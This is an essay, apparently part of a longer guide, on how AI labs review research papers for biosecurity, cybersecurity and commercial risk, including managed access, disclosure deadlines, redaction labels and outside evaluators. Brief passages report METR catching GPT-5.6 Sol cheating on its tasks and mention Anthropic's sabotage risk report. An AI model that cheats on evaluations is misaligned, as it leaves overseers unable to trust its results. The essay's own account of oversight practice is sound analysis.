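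A rule about notice doesn't help if nearly everyone breaks it, because a manager can then enforce it only against the papers she dislikes. Google asked for two weeks to review a paper, but according to an employees' letter quoted in Vice's *Google's Firing of an Ethics Researcher Shows the Limits*, most approvals came right before the deadline and 41% came after it. Dean cited short notice as an objection to Gebru's paper.

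Authors also learn which words get a paper flagged. If a flag means months of delay, a sensible author will avoid those words, and she may not feel dishonest about it. Suppose this cuts the share of risky papers the form catches from 90% to 60%. The lab now misses eight of the 20 risky papers instead of two, while the reviewer still reads about 110 papers.

Reducing the delay and risk that a flag brings works better than harsher penalties for bad answers, which would probably make authors more careful about wording than about danger. This is one reason the trained reviewer has only five days and can't refuse a paper. The questions should also be hard to answer evasively. The protein-design paper could truthfully be called a study of sequence modelling, so it might get through if the form only had a question about topics. On the invented lab's form, the author must say whether the model can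 propose proteins that don't exist in nature, and she can only answer yes.

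## Finding reviewers who know biosecurity and cybersecurity

The protein-design researcher has answered yes on her paper's form, so somebody now has to work out whether her model's ability to propose new proteins is dangerous. A machine-learning scientist can tell whether the model works and whether another team could rebuild it, but usually not whether its proteins would help anyone cause harm, because that depends on laboratory work he has never done. He could easily overreact to a routine result or approve a serious one.

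### What a specialist has to judge

A specialist has to find out how much of the content is already public, because withholding a textbook fact protects nobody. The specialist also has to consider whether the paper combines scattered facts into a working method, which may save a malicious reader months even if each fact was already public.

The reviewer also has to estimate how much skill a reader would still need to cause harm. A biological design on a computer can't hurt anyone until somebody makes it in a laboratory, which is difficult. Software offers much less protection, because if a paper includes a working attack program, an unskilled reader may only have to run it. A cybersecurity specialist therefore needs to know whether the program works reliably or only on the author's own machine.

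The reviewer also needs to know whether a defence exists and whether people use it. Willis (2025), who announced a new policy for Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws, pointed out that a flaw isn't fixed for users until they install the update. That may be months after one company sent the fix to another.

Even people who know both AI and biology may not be able to answer all of this alone. In autumn 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann, a protein engineer there, wondered whether freely available AI tools could rewrite a known toxin so that DNA companies would no longer recognise it. These companies make DNA to order and screen orders for dangerous sequences. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, they could produce the redesigned proteins themselves, but they had to ask two large DNA companies whether their screening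 would catch the proteins, and found that it didn't.

Wittmann said on a Microsoft Research podcast that the makers of the screening software fixed this first problem within a week or two. The team then widened the test to 72 proteins, mostly toxins and a few from viruses, to see whether the fix worked more generally. GlobalSpec reports that the software caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences after the fixes. *Science* published the study in October 2025. A follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, put four of the fixed programs through a harder test. Two did well without changes, and the other two improved after upgrades.

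The defence therefore helps but is incomplete. The size of the threat is also uncertain, because the team judged the redesigned proteins by computer prediction and didn't show that they would work. A reviewer who knew only that the proteins had passed the screening would probably overestimate the danger.

### Where to find the expertise

A lab can hire specialists, pay consultants, ask a specialist non-profit or go to a government body with classified knowledge. The table gives rough expectations, not measurements.

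| Source | Speed | Independence | Confidentiality | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house staff | Days | Weak, unless the lab protects them | Strong | A full salary, even in quiet months |
| Paid consultants | Days, once they have a contract | Moderate, because they want more work | Depends on the contract | An hourly fee |
| Specialist non-profits | Weeks | Good, if the lab isn't a major funder | Good, but they may want to warn others | A fee or a grant |
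| Government bodies | Months | Free of the company, but not of politics | Strong, but they may be unable to explain their advice | Little money, a lot of staff time |

In-house specialists can read a whole draft the day it arrives, and they learn what the lab's models can do. But no single biologist knows all of biology, and a company can move its experts to a department with its own interests, as Google did.

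Consultants can supply narrow knowledge for a few hours. In the invented lab, 22 papers a year reach the panel. If each needed four hours of a consultant's time, the lab would buy 88 hours a year. At an invented rate of $300 an hour, that would cost $26,400, much less than another full-time employee. Signing consultants up is harder, and it has to happen before a paper arrives because negotiating a confidentiality agreement can take longer than the panel's ten days. The author also shouldn't choose the consultant, since she will know who tends to approve papers.

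Google DeepMind consulted outside experts before it released AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts how proteins interact with other molecules, in May 2024. *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (Griffin, Howard and colleagues, 2024) puts their number at more than 50, in fields from DNA synthesis to virology and national security. That count covers the whole development of AlphaFold, so it probably includes the 30 or more consulted for the earlier release. The release also went through DeepMind's usual staff assessment and council review.

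The assessors compared AlphaFold 3 with what people could already use, including other prediction tools and a public database that contains viral protein structures. They concluded that the model did not materially increase the risk. This comparison is sensible, but it becomes more lenient with every release. Once a lab has published one model, the next looks only slightly more dangerous than what is available, and several small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Griffin and colleagues report the company's conclusion but not each expert's verdict, so a reader can't tell how many of the 50 agreed.

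Specialist non-profits see similar problems at several labs, which makes them good at spotting what is new. They often have a public position too. NTI, for example, proposes in *AIxBio* that only validated users should have access to biological AI tools that add to the risk. An author who believes in open publication might reasonably ask for a second reader with a different view. Experts with no ties to any lab may also be hard to find. By July 2026, DeepMind alone had more than 15 partnerships on biological threats with governments, scientists and biosecurity groups, according to The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats*.

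### Asking the government

Some of what a reviewer needs to know is secret. A physicist outside government may see nothing wrong with a sentence about nuclear engineering that a government scientist would recognise as sensitive.

Anthropic worked on this problem with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons. Agency staff spent a year testing Anthropic's Claude models in a secure setting, then gave the company a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a classification level that allowed them to share it. Anthropic used it to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations automatically.

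The agency couldn't share its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy, so they tested the classifier on invented prompts, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones and labelled 96.2% correctly overall.

These results are encouraging but are weak evidence about false alarms. Judging by the percentages, only about a quarter of the prompts, or roughly 80, were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 2% of harmless conversations would still have about a 20% chance of flagging none of those 80. In real use, the program did flag some harmless conversations about news from the Middle East, which a further check cleared.

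The partnership dealt with chatbot conversations, but a lab could use the same method for papers. Government experts could write a list of warning signs, the lab's own reviewers could check drafts against it, and the experts could then read only the few papers that match. This would save months of waiting, though the list would have the same blind spots as any list of topics.

A lab can also lose a government reviewer for reasons unrelated to the paper. In February 2026, the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over AI safeguards (PBS NewsHour, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). The Energy Department, which includes the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), then began reviewing all its contracts with the company (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026).

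Some cooperation continued. In June, a US official said that Anthropic had tested its Mythos model with American intelligence agencies, but that same month the administration ordered the company to keep foreign nationals from using its latest models (NDTV's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities In Classified US Government Systems*). A lab that relies on the government's advice therefore also depends on its goodwill, so it should have a second source of advice.

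The US Commerce Department's AI testing centre is another option, at least for models. By May 2026 it had agreements with five labs and had run more than 40 evaluations, and it can run some of its tests in classified settings, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

### Telling fewer people, and telling them less

Each expert who reads a dangerous passage could leak it, lose it or decide alone to publish it. If each reader had a 1% chance of letting it out (an invented figure), the chance that at least one would do so is about 3% with three readers and 39% with 50. A lab therefore shouldn't treat a long list of advisers as proof of caution, though DeepMind's 50 experts presumably didn't all read sensitive material.

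The Microsoft team ran into this problem early. Horvitz had prepared the toxin study as a case for a workshop in October 2023. Greg McKelvey, then biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, took part. According to The Tech (2025), he was holding a copy of the paper when he told the researchers that they probably shouldn't distribute it.

Jacob Beal, a scientist at a company that makes screening software, helped the team decide whom to tell. They reasoned that people with the skill and tools to repeat the experiment within a few hours might as well join the group, since secrecy would hardly slow them down. That is a good way to judge whom secrecy can stop, but it doesn't show whether those people will be careful with what they learn. A lab should still ask whether it needs their help.

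A lab can limit what each reviewer sees in several ways. It can start with a general question, such as whether current screening would catch a certain type of protein, and show the passage only to reviewers who can't answer without it. It can remove the training details before an outside biologist reads the biology sections. It can also have reviewers read on a secure machine, without copying or emailing the text.

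Reviewers give worse advice if the lab takes these precautions too far. At least one specialist should still read everything, as the invented lab's biosecurity reviewer does, while the others see only what they need to answer their own questions.

Confidentiality can also keep a warning from the people who need it. Anthropic runs Project Glasswing, in which partner organisations use Mythos to find security flaws. Partners originally had to keep their findings inside the programme. In May 2026, Anthropic changed the terms to let them share findings with regulators, software maintainers and the public, provided they followed responsible-disclosure standards (Quartz, 2026).

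### An outside gatekeeper

The Microsoft team also had to decide what to publish. In July 2024, after working in confidence for ten months, it told DNA companies worldwide about the problem and the repair. Wittmann said that the first version of the paper took a month to write, and that deciding what to put in it took another year and a half to nearly two years. Some of that time overlapped with the repairs, but it was still far longer than most authors would tolerate.

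The team tried leaving out the more sensitive details and explaining why. The peer reviewers at *Science* then asked for some of those details, which was reasonable because reviewers can't check a result without its methods. The team responded with a managed-access arrangement, which Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes. The paper is public, but IBBIS, a biosecurity non-profit, holds the most sensitive data and software.

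A researcher who wants the material tells IBBIS who she is, where she works and what she plans to do with it. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and she signs a usage agreement with non-disclosure terms before receiving anything. The material is in three tiers: the redesigned sequences, the same sequences with their screening results, and the software. The conditions can be stricter for tiers that would be more helpful to someone with bad intentions. If IBBIS refuses a request, it lists its reasons and invites the researcher to reply if she thinks they are wrong.

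Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the programme permanently. An endowment protects IBBIS's independence better than an annual grant, which a displeased sponsor can stop. The arrangement also provides for releasing material when the danger has passed, and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

The arrangement has a clear advantage over letting the company control access, because IBBIS has no product to protect and no reason to refuse a competitor. But IBBIS is not completely independent of the study, because its technical lead, Tessa Alexanian, is one of the paper's authors, and Microsoft paid for the programme. The arrangement would be more reassuring if IBBIS published how many people applied, how many it refused and how long applicants waited.

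The effort seems to have improved the paper. Alexanian said the authors put a lot of information back between the December 2024 preprint and the final version, after asking whether each item would change the risk. Scientists told her they found the study more convincing than earlier warnings because it contained data. Withholding too much can therefore also reduce safety, because defenders may not believe in a danger if they haven't seen the evidence for it.

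### Fixed deadlines for software flaws

Cybersecurity has an older way to handle this problem, called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the affected vendor privately and gives it a fixed time, usually 90 days, to repair the flaw before she publishes.

Google Project Zero (2019) publishes its report 30 days after the vendor releases a fix, provided the fix comes within 90 days. Otherwise it publishes on day 90. A fix on day 20 therefore leads to publication on day 50, and a fix on day 80 to publication on day 110.

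This gives both sides less control over the date. The vendor can influence it by working faster, but can't postpone it forever by promising a repair. The finder has committed herself in advance, so she can't easily publish early to attract attention or delay to please a business partner. Since July 2025, Google Project Zero has also announced that it has reported a flaw, and the deadline, within about a week of doing so, which lets anyone see whether the date slips. Its *Reporting Transparency* lists flaws reported to Apple on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

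A lab could use the same rule for a paper about a weakness in another company's AI system. The author would then know the date from the start instead of facing an open-ended wait. The rule is less useful if the weakness is in the lab's own system, because the vendor and the finder then have the same boss. Somebody outside the product team would have to enforce the deadline.

Rigid deadlines cause trouble too. Google and Microsoft quarrelled over one in 2015 (Tech Brew). AI has made the problem worse because it finds flaws faster than people repair them. Anthropic uses Claude to search open-source software, which is often the work of a few volunteers, and has outside security firms check the findings (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). By 22 May 2026, it had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 repairs (Coopersmith, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, 2026).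 By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 and knew of 629 repairs (Anthropic, 2026).

Even if all 629 repairs were for flaws reported by May, about 60% of those early flaws still had no known repair more than five months later. Some maintainers may have repaired flaws without telling anyone. But a 90-day limit doesn't guarantee a defence, and publishing full details at the deadline without one could leave users exposed.

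The method also needs somebody who can fix the problem. In the Microsoft study, the makers of screening software did this, as a vendor would. For many biological dangers nobody can, so a 90-day delay would only postpone the harm.

### When two experts disagree

Microsoft's team asked government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts how much it should publish. Some wanted full openness so that people could check the work and build defences, while others thought nothing should be shared because the possible consequences were too terrible. Alexanian concluded that biotechnology has no consensus on how to handle information hazards, and she wasn't sure that cybersecurity had much of one either.

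This is good evidence that serious experts disagree, but it comes from one unusually difficult project and doesn't show how often they disagree. In the ICLR cases, usually only one reviewer raised the concern, but the others' silence doesn't necessarily mean they disagreed, and probably few of them were security specialists. A lab could measure its own rate of disagreement by having two specialists judge the same papers separately.

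When two experts disagree about a paper, the lab should find out what they disagree about before it asks a third. If one thinks the content is already public and the other doesn't, somebody can search for it. If they disagree about how hard the laboratory work is, the lab needs a reviewer who has done that work rather than a famous biologist from another field. If they agree on the facts but not on how much risk is acceptable, more expertise won't settle it, and whoever has the final say must decide.

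Sometimes the disagreement doesn't affect the decision. Suppose one expert puts the chance that a passage leads to serious harm at 2% and the other at 20%, and the harm would be 100 times as large as the benefit of publishing. Withholding is better whenever the chance is above 1%, so both estimates lead to the same decision. If the harm were only ten times as large, the threshold would be 10%, which is between the two estimates, and the lab would have to work out who is right. These numbers are invented, and nobody can estimate such chances precisely, but writing down rough estimates can prevent a long argument.

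### Reviewing the appendix

The invented lab sends the protein paper's appendix to a panel of three: its biosecurity reviewer, a machine-learning scientist from another team, and a protein biologist who works at a non-profit and already has a contract. The first two read everything. The biologist reads the appendix on a secure machine, with the commercial training details removed. Each panel member spends four hours on the review and writes a verdict before talking to the others. A DNA-screening specialist spends an hour on a general question about existing defences without seeing the appendix.

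By day seven they have used 13 hours, and they disagree. The biologist would publish the material because she thinks it is already public. The biosecurity reviewer would withhold it because she thinks the appendix puts it together in a way that saves a malicious reader a lot of work. The machine-learning scientist is unsure. He spends six hours checking whether each item is in the literature. He does the search because he has already read the appendix, so the lab doesn't have to show it to anyone new. He finds most of the items, but not the part that connects them.

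The panel still can't agree on day ten, so the head of research and the biosecurity reviewer decide. Each spends two hours on it, bringing the total to 23 hours over at most 15 working days. They publish the items that were already public and give the connecting part to an outside body, which will share it with vetted researchers. They can decide so quickly only because the lab had already arranged this access route, whereas Microsoft's team had to invent one.

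The author receives a general explanation of the danger. The lab reviews the withheld part again after a year, because by then someone else may have published the same thing or built a better defence.

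## Telling hazard grounds from commercial grounds

In the argument over the protein paper, the biosecurity reviewer objects on hazard grounds, while the patent lawyer and the communications department object on commercial grounds. Objections in a real company are often harder to classify. An author may hear only that her paper "raises concerns", and she can't respond until she knows what kind of concerns they are.

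### Why people mix them up

A company may withhold a paper to protect the public or to protect its sales. An outsider who never sees the paper can't tell which, and the author may not know either.

The same people also often judge both the hazard and the commercial grounds. An executive responsible for safety and revenue can dislike a paper on both grounds and, without being dishonest, may not ask himself which one decided the matter.

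Safety is also a more respectable reason than commercial interest. A manager who says that a paper would help competitors can expect an argument about openness, while one who says that it could be misused sounds responsible. The author can hardly check the claim of misuse, because a full explanation might spread the danger. Someone who raises a hazard ground can therefore give less justification, which makes it tempting to people who lack good reasons.

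A company may also classify a hazardous method as a trade secret, because calling it proprietary attracts less attention than calling it dangerous. Once the method has lost its commercial value, the company might release it without anyone asking whether it is safe.

### One sentence in the GPT-4 report

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is the best-known example of mixed grounds. OpenAI wrote that it left out the model's size and design, the hardware, the computing power, the way it built the training data and the training method "given both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models.

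That sentence covers at least five kinds of detail without matching any of them to a reason. The choice of hardware probably matters mainly to competitors, while the training method could conceivably help someone build a dangerous model, but readers can't tell whether OpenAI saw it that way. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that both reasons were "self evident". According to Analytics India Magazine's *Stop Questioning OpenAI’s Open-Source Policy*, he also said that staying ahead of the competition had been the top priority at first. If so, OpenAI would probably have withheld the same details even without safety concerns.

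OpenAI published a long account of the model's risks alongside the report. It also promised further technical details to outsiders who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. This was a good idea, because someone who has seen the details can judge whether competition or safety is the reason for withholding each one. But OpenAI didn't name the outsiders in that passage or set a date for reconsidering the decision.

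### How companies word their refusals now

By 2026 some refusals had become more specific, at least in safety reports. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of the most powerful models to publish certain safety documents. They may cut material to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but not to avoid embarrassment. They must describe what kind of material they cut and why, as far as they can without defeating the purpose of the cut, and keep the uncut text for five years. The rules don't cover ordinary research papers, but a lab could easily adopt them for those too.

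Legal compliance could become the new vague reason for withholding information. Martinez (2025), in a law review article, points out that a developer may claim it has to cut another company's confidential information to comply with federal or state law. It is unclear which justifications would be enough and how much the developer could cut.

Anthropic gives a similar list of reasons for cutting material from the public versions of its risk reports: legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and privacy, though it says there may be others. It promises to disclose every cut and to try to justify each one briefly. For example, the table of contents in its *Risk Report* (2026) has an entry that reads "[Appendix redacted]". Readers can therefore tell that something is missing, whereas a paper that a company blocks usually leaves no trace.

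Outsiders can check such labels only if they see the redacted text. In a pilot, METR (2025) compared Anthropic's drafts with and without the redactions and obtained further private evidence. The LessWrong forum post *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report* called this a great way to report on risks without leaking sensitive information.

METR did the same for a report on Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic cut five passages, four of them to protect intellectual property. One of those four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and METR still accepted the label. Anthropic cut the fifth for public safety. METR would have labelled it "public safety and operational security", which suggests the cut also protected Anthropic's own operations.

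Five passages are too few to estimate an error rate. But two of Anthropic's labels were slightly imprecise even though it knew an outsider would read the passages, so labels that nobody checks are probably worse. METR agreed that publishing the passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, though it thought Anthropic could have published part of one.

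### Questions that help to separate the grounds

Asking an objector whether he would still object if a rival had already published the same thing may not show whether his grounds are commercial or about hazard. A commercial objection to a technique should disappear, because a company can't protect a secret that everyone can read, but most of the hazard may disappear too. For the same reason, California's legal definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from information in a model's output that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form. If the objection survives, the objector may be worried about the company's image, or the paper may be more useful to a malicious reader than the rival's version.

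The question is more useful if we suppose that every competitor already knows the result privately but the public does not. The lawyer would then have little left to protect, but the biosecurity reviewer would be as worried as before, because the person she fears still wouldn't know the result.

The objector should also say whether a fixed delay would solve the problem. It often does for a commercial ground, which is why DeepMind's reported embargo lasted six months. But some trade secrets stay valuable for decades, and some hazards fade once a defence is in place, as software flaws do when users install the fix, so it helps to ask what will change during the delay. If the company will have filed a patent or launched a product, the ground is commercial. If DNA companies will have updated their screening, it is a hazard ground, and the delay should end when they have done so, whatever the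 date. If nobody can name anything that will change, the delay is in effect a refusal.

Under managed access, the people a company keeps out are better evidence of its grounds than its willingness to share. A biosecurity reviewer should be content to let a careful scientist at a rival company read the sensitive part, but a patent lawyer would object to that scientist no matter how careful she was. Willingness to share proves little because companies sometimes show secrets to outsiders who promise to keep them, as Anthropic did with METR.

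The dispute over AlphaFold 3 illustrates these questions. DeepMind described the model in *Nature* in May 2024 without releasing its code. Scientists could use it only through a website, for non-commercial work, with a limit of ten predictions a day and restrictions on which molecules they could study. Magdalena Skipper, *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, told Retraction Watch that the journal considers many factors in decisions about code availability, including biosecurity (*Nature earns ire over lack of code availability*, 2024). DeepMind had said that the website struck the right balance between access for research and commercial interests, according to a *Nature* article quoted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*. DeepMind's spin-off, Isomorphic Labs, was using the model to develop drugs. ASBMB's opinion piece *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*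 notes that DeepMind never explicitly gave biosecurity as its reason, although Skipper seemed to suggest it.

Most of the evidence suggests that DeepMind withheld the code for commercial reasons. After scientists protested, it quickly promised to release the code within six months, and it did so that November. If the code had been seriously dangerous, the protest would not have made it safer to release. DeepMind's own assessment had also found that the model did not materially increase the risk, although that finding may have depended on the website's limits.

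The terms of the later release also look commercial. Only academics could get the trained parameters the model needs to make predictions, and they had to apply. Goddard (2024), in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, told a mailing list that approval took two or three days. Limiting access to academics excluded every drug company, including the most careful ones. Still, requiring a university affiliation is a rough check on who is applying, so the terms may have served both commercial and safety purposes. The website's restrictions on molecules are harder to classify, because small molecules include both medicines and poisons.

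Finally, the lab should ask whether the objection is about the paper's content or the company's image. If gentler wording would satisfy the objector, the objection is about image, because changing the tone doesn't make a dangerous method safer. By this test, Google's requests to soften papers were about image. The test works less well for an unfixed security flaw in the company's own product, which is both embarrassing and hazardous. Once users have the fix, only the embarrassment remains, and the company should let the author publish.

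These questions cannot sort an objection that has both good hazard grounds and good commercial grounds. Suppose a new technique cuts the cost of training a model by 90%. A competitor would want it, and so might a malicious group that could not otherwise afford such a model. The lab has to treat the technique as both a commercial secret and a hazard, and decide separately how long each reason lasts. The material stays restricted until neither reason applies, but everyone should know which reasons still do.

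### The case for keeping secrets

Companies have good reasons to keep some research secret. A training method may take months of failed experiments to develop, and a competitor who reads about it can use it without doing that work.

A company has little legal recourse once it has published its own secret. Broadly, the law protects a trade secret only while it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company can sue someone who steals the secret but not someone who reads it in a journal, and withdrawing the article doesn't restore the protection. A patent still protects a method after publication, but applying for one eventually makes the method public. The patent may also be hard to enforce, because a company can rarely see how a competitor trained its model.

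Even sharing a secret in private can carry legal risk. Anthropic gives the outside reviewers of its risk reports nearly everything, but it may withhold information if sharing it would endanger its legal right to treat that information as confidential. It expects this to be uncommon and says it would not withhold something merely because it was sensitive or might leak. A company may also have promised to protect a partner's data, and it can't break that promise just because its scientists want to publish.

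Some secrecy may allow more publication overall. If a company had to choose between publishing every detail of a paper and publishing nothing, it would often publish nothing. It might also stop paying for research that competitors could copy immediately.

These arguments are strongest for techniques and much weaker for a result that makes a product look bad, because a competitor can't build much with such a result and customers would reasonably want to know it. The arguments also rarely justify keeping a technique secret forever. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a secret is worth the same amount every month until competitors learn it, and that each month they have a 10% chance of discovering it or hiring someone who knows it. The secret then lasts ten months on average.

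| Delay before publication | Share of the secret's value that the company keeps |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 47% |
| 12 months | 72% |
| 24 months | 92% |
| Forever | 100% |

Here, refusing forever gains the company only 8% more than a two-year delay, but the author never gets to publish. If the monthly chance were 20%, a six-month delay would keep 74% of the value. Nobody knows the real chance exactly, but a lawyer who asks for a long delay should have to give an estimate and explain it.

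### Five remedies

A lab that accepts an objection still has to choose what to do about it. It has five main options, from the mildest to the most severe:

- It can publish the paper as the author wrote it, perhaps after warning the departments that will have to answer questions about it.
- It can edit the paper, which means removing a detail or describing it more generally.
- It can delay all or part of the paper until a stated date or event.
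- It can arrange managed access to the sensitive part and publish the rest.
- It can refuse to publish the material at all.

Editing is quick, but it can make a result impossible to check. DeepMind published pseudocode, an outline of the program's steps, instead of AlphaFold 3's code. Critics wrote in a letter to *Nature* that turning this into a working program would take months, and that restricted access might still prevent anyone from confirming the results. One of them, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper for the journal without seeing the code, though he had asked for it repeatedly.

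Anthropic's standard for redacting risk reports is also useful for judging when cuts to a paper go too far. It calls a report "significantly redacted" if someone who read only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agreed with its conclusions. A lab could refuse to publish a paper cut to that extent unless an outside scientist has seen the missing part, so that the company doesn't get the prestige of a scientific paper for something closer to an announcement.

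Labs can also remove more than they need to. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic cut one incident entirely from its August 2026 risk report. Anthropic had asked one of its Claude models to review the report, and the review included the objection that the incident could have been described in more general terms. Anthropic called the review's criticisms fair. To avoid this mistake, whoever picks a remedy should have to explain in writing why each milder one would not be enough.

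### A record with one line for each ground

The lab can keep hazard and commercial grounds apart by recording them separately. A decision record is a short form for any flagged paper that someone wants to change, delay or block. It has one line for each ground, and each line lists the person who decides, the evidence, the remedy and the date the restriction expires. A passage that is both a commercial secret and a hazard gets two lines.

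Only someone qualified to judge hazards can sign a hazard line. This stops a lawyer from adding "could also be misused" to strengthen a weak commercial argument, and it stops a biosecurity reviewer from deciding what is worth hiding from competitors.

Commercial and hazard restrictions should expire differently. A commercial restriction ends automatically on its date unless the decider renews it with new evidence, since the worst likely result of forgetting to renew it is that the company loses some money. A hazard restriction should stay in force until someone has reviewed the material again, because a missed review should not release dangerous details. A reviewer could then hold material forever by never reviewing it, so the auditors report overdue reviews to the board.

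The record has drawbacks. A precise description of a hazard may show a malicious reader where to look, so the author's copy sometimes has to be vague. The company's lawyers may also dislike a written statement that the communications department wanted to hide a product's weakness, because a court might order the company to produce it. Some objectors will therefore prefer to phone. The lab can tell its deciders to ignore any objection that isn't on the record, but a conversation with the chief executive may still influence them.

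### Three decisions on the protein-design paper

The patent lawyer first writes that the training details are valuable and that someone could misuse them. The biosecurity reviewer, who has read the whole paper, declines to sign the second claim, which leaves only the commercial one. She thinks the details would help a competitor match the model's quality but would be of little use to someone who wanted to cause harm, because that person could already use older public models.

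The lawyer's evidence covers five training settings. A search shows that a rival has already published two of them, so those two stay in the paper. The lawyer estimates that competitors have about a 20% chance each month of working out the other three, and the head of research agrees to hold these back for six months. She refuses to delay the whole paper because leaving out the three settings protects the same secret. The journal's peer reviewers see the three settings in confidence. A note in the paper gives the date when they will appear and explains that the settings were left out for commercial reasons.

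The communications department agrees that the product result is correct and would settle for a gentler sentence, so its objection is about image. The product team looks for factual errors and finds none. The head of research publishes the result as the author wrote it and gives the communications department two weeks' notice to prepare its answers.

The head of research and the biosecurity reviewer had already decided on the appendix, and the record now includes their reasons.

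| Part | Ground | Who decides | Evidence | Remedy | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three training settings | Commercial: trade secret | Head of research, advised by the patent lawyer | No one else has published them | Edit now, publish later | Ends after 6 months |
| Product result | Commercial: reputation | Head of research, advised by communications | The result is correct | Publish | No restriction |
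| Connecting part of the appendix | Hazard | Head of research and biosecurity reviewer together | A search found the other items in public, but not this one | Managed access through an outside body | Review after 12 months |

The author gets a copy, so she can see that only one of the restrictions is due to the worry about biology. She may still think six months is too long for the training settings, but she knows whose estimate to challenge.

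## Papers written with or by outsiders

A company can refuse to publish an employee's paper because it owns the work and she has promised to keep its secrets. It has no such power over an outsider until she signs an agreement. When a university scientist, visiting researcher or outside evaluator writes all or part of a paper, her contract mostly determines who has the final say, so she should read it before the work starts.

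### University co-authors and visitors

A company can stall a joint paper with a university scientist by refusing permission to its own employee, because journals generally require every author to agree to a submission. The university scientist doesn't need the company's permission herself. She could publish her part alone if her co-author agreed to take his name off, unless she had promised to keep the company's data or methods confidential.

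When a company pays for research at a university, the contract commonly lets the company review and delay a paper but not block it. The researchers send the company their manuscript, typically about 30 days before they submit it. The company can ask them to remove confidential information that it supplied, and to wait while it files for a patent, often for another 30 to 60 days. After that they can publish, whatever the company thinks of the results.

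Universities have practical reasons to refuse sponsors a veto over publication. Doctoral students have to publish their theses. In the United States, openly published science is largely exempt from export controls, and a university can lose that exemption if a sponsor has the right to forbid publication. Letting a sponsor check only for its own secrets and for patentable ideas doesn't endanger the exemption.

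Under the usual clause, a sponsor that supplied the data can still hinder publication by calling the data confidential, because a finding is hard to publish without the data behind it. A careful contract therefore says that the results themselves never count as the sponsor's confidential information.

A visiting researcher who works inside the company for several months will probably sign much the same confidentiality agreement as an employee. Her university's policy may not protect her if the university isn't a party to that agreement.

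### Outside economists at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Economic Research Exchange*, the announcement of its programme for outside economists, promises "credible, independent evidence" on AI's economic effects. Under the request for proposals issued in June (OpenAI, 2026), each project receives a $25,000 grant, $7,500 a month for an assistant, and access to data on how people use OpenAI's products, under a confidentiality agreement. The researchers design the study and analyse the data independently, but they have to "coordinate" publication through an agreed OpenAI review for accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context".

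These terms are much vaguer than the usual university clause. They set no time limit and no procedure for when the economist and the company still disagree. Checks for privacy and legal compliance are easy to justify when the data come from millions of users, but "appropriate context" could mean a sentence about who was in the sample or a paragraph defending ChatGPT.

The researchers must also share intermediate findings with OpenAI's economists. This should catch mistakes, since those economists know the data best, but it also gives the company early notice of an unwelcome result. OpenAI calls all these terms preliminary, and a signed contract could be better or worse for the researchers. Before signing, they should ask for a deadline and a statement that they may publish when it passes.

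### Evaluators who sign confidentiality agreements

An outside evaluator tests a company's model and reports on what it can do. In its first pilots, on GPT-4 and Claude, the evaluator METR had no right to tell the public what it found. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* sensibly asks people not to describe these pilots as audits.

METR tested GPT-5 in August 2025, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report before publication. METR noted in the report that no other report on its website had required such approval. Lucas Sato of METR later listed the cuts: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report. He said none of them affected the conclusions or tone.

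The same two departments had to approve METR's *GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), published in June. METR had an informal understanding that the departments would check only for confidential material, and reported that the review changed no conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

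The approved text included the unflattering finding that METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on its tasks more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. A communications department that wanted to suppress bad news would probably have removed that finding first.

An evaluator can avoid these terms by testing a model that anyone can use. METR's *Featured Research* labels each assessment "Partnership" or "No company involvement", and its June 2025 report on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen is labelled "No company involvement". But the evaluator then has to do without the kind of help OpenAI gave for GPT-5.6 Sol: the model's unedited reasoning, a version without the usual safety restrictions, and answers to a questionnaire about risk.

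Confidentiality also limits what evaluators can say outside their reports. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) tells staff not to use non-public information when commenting on AI companies. A reporter who asks an evaluator for an opinion of a lab may therefore get a less informed answer than the evaluator could give.

Government evaluators don't need a company's money, but unless the law gives them access to its models, they need its cooperation. Without access, a right to publish is of little use to them because they have nothing to test. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

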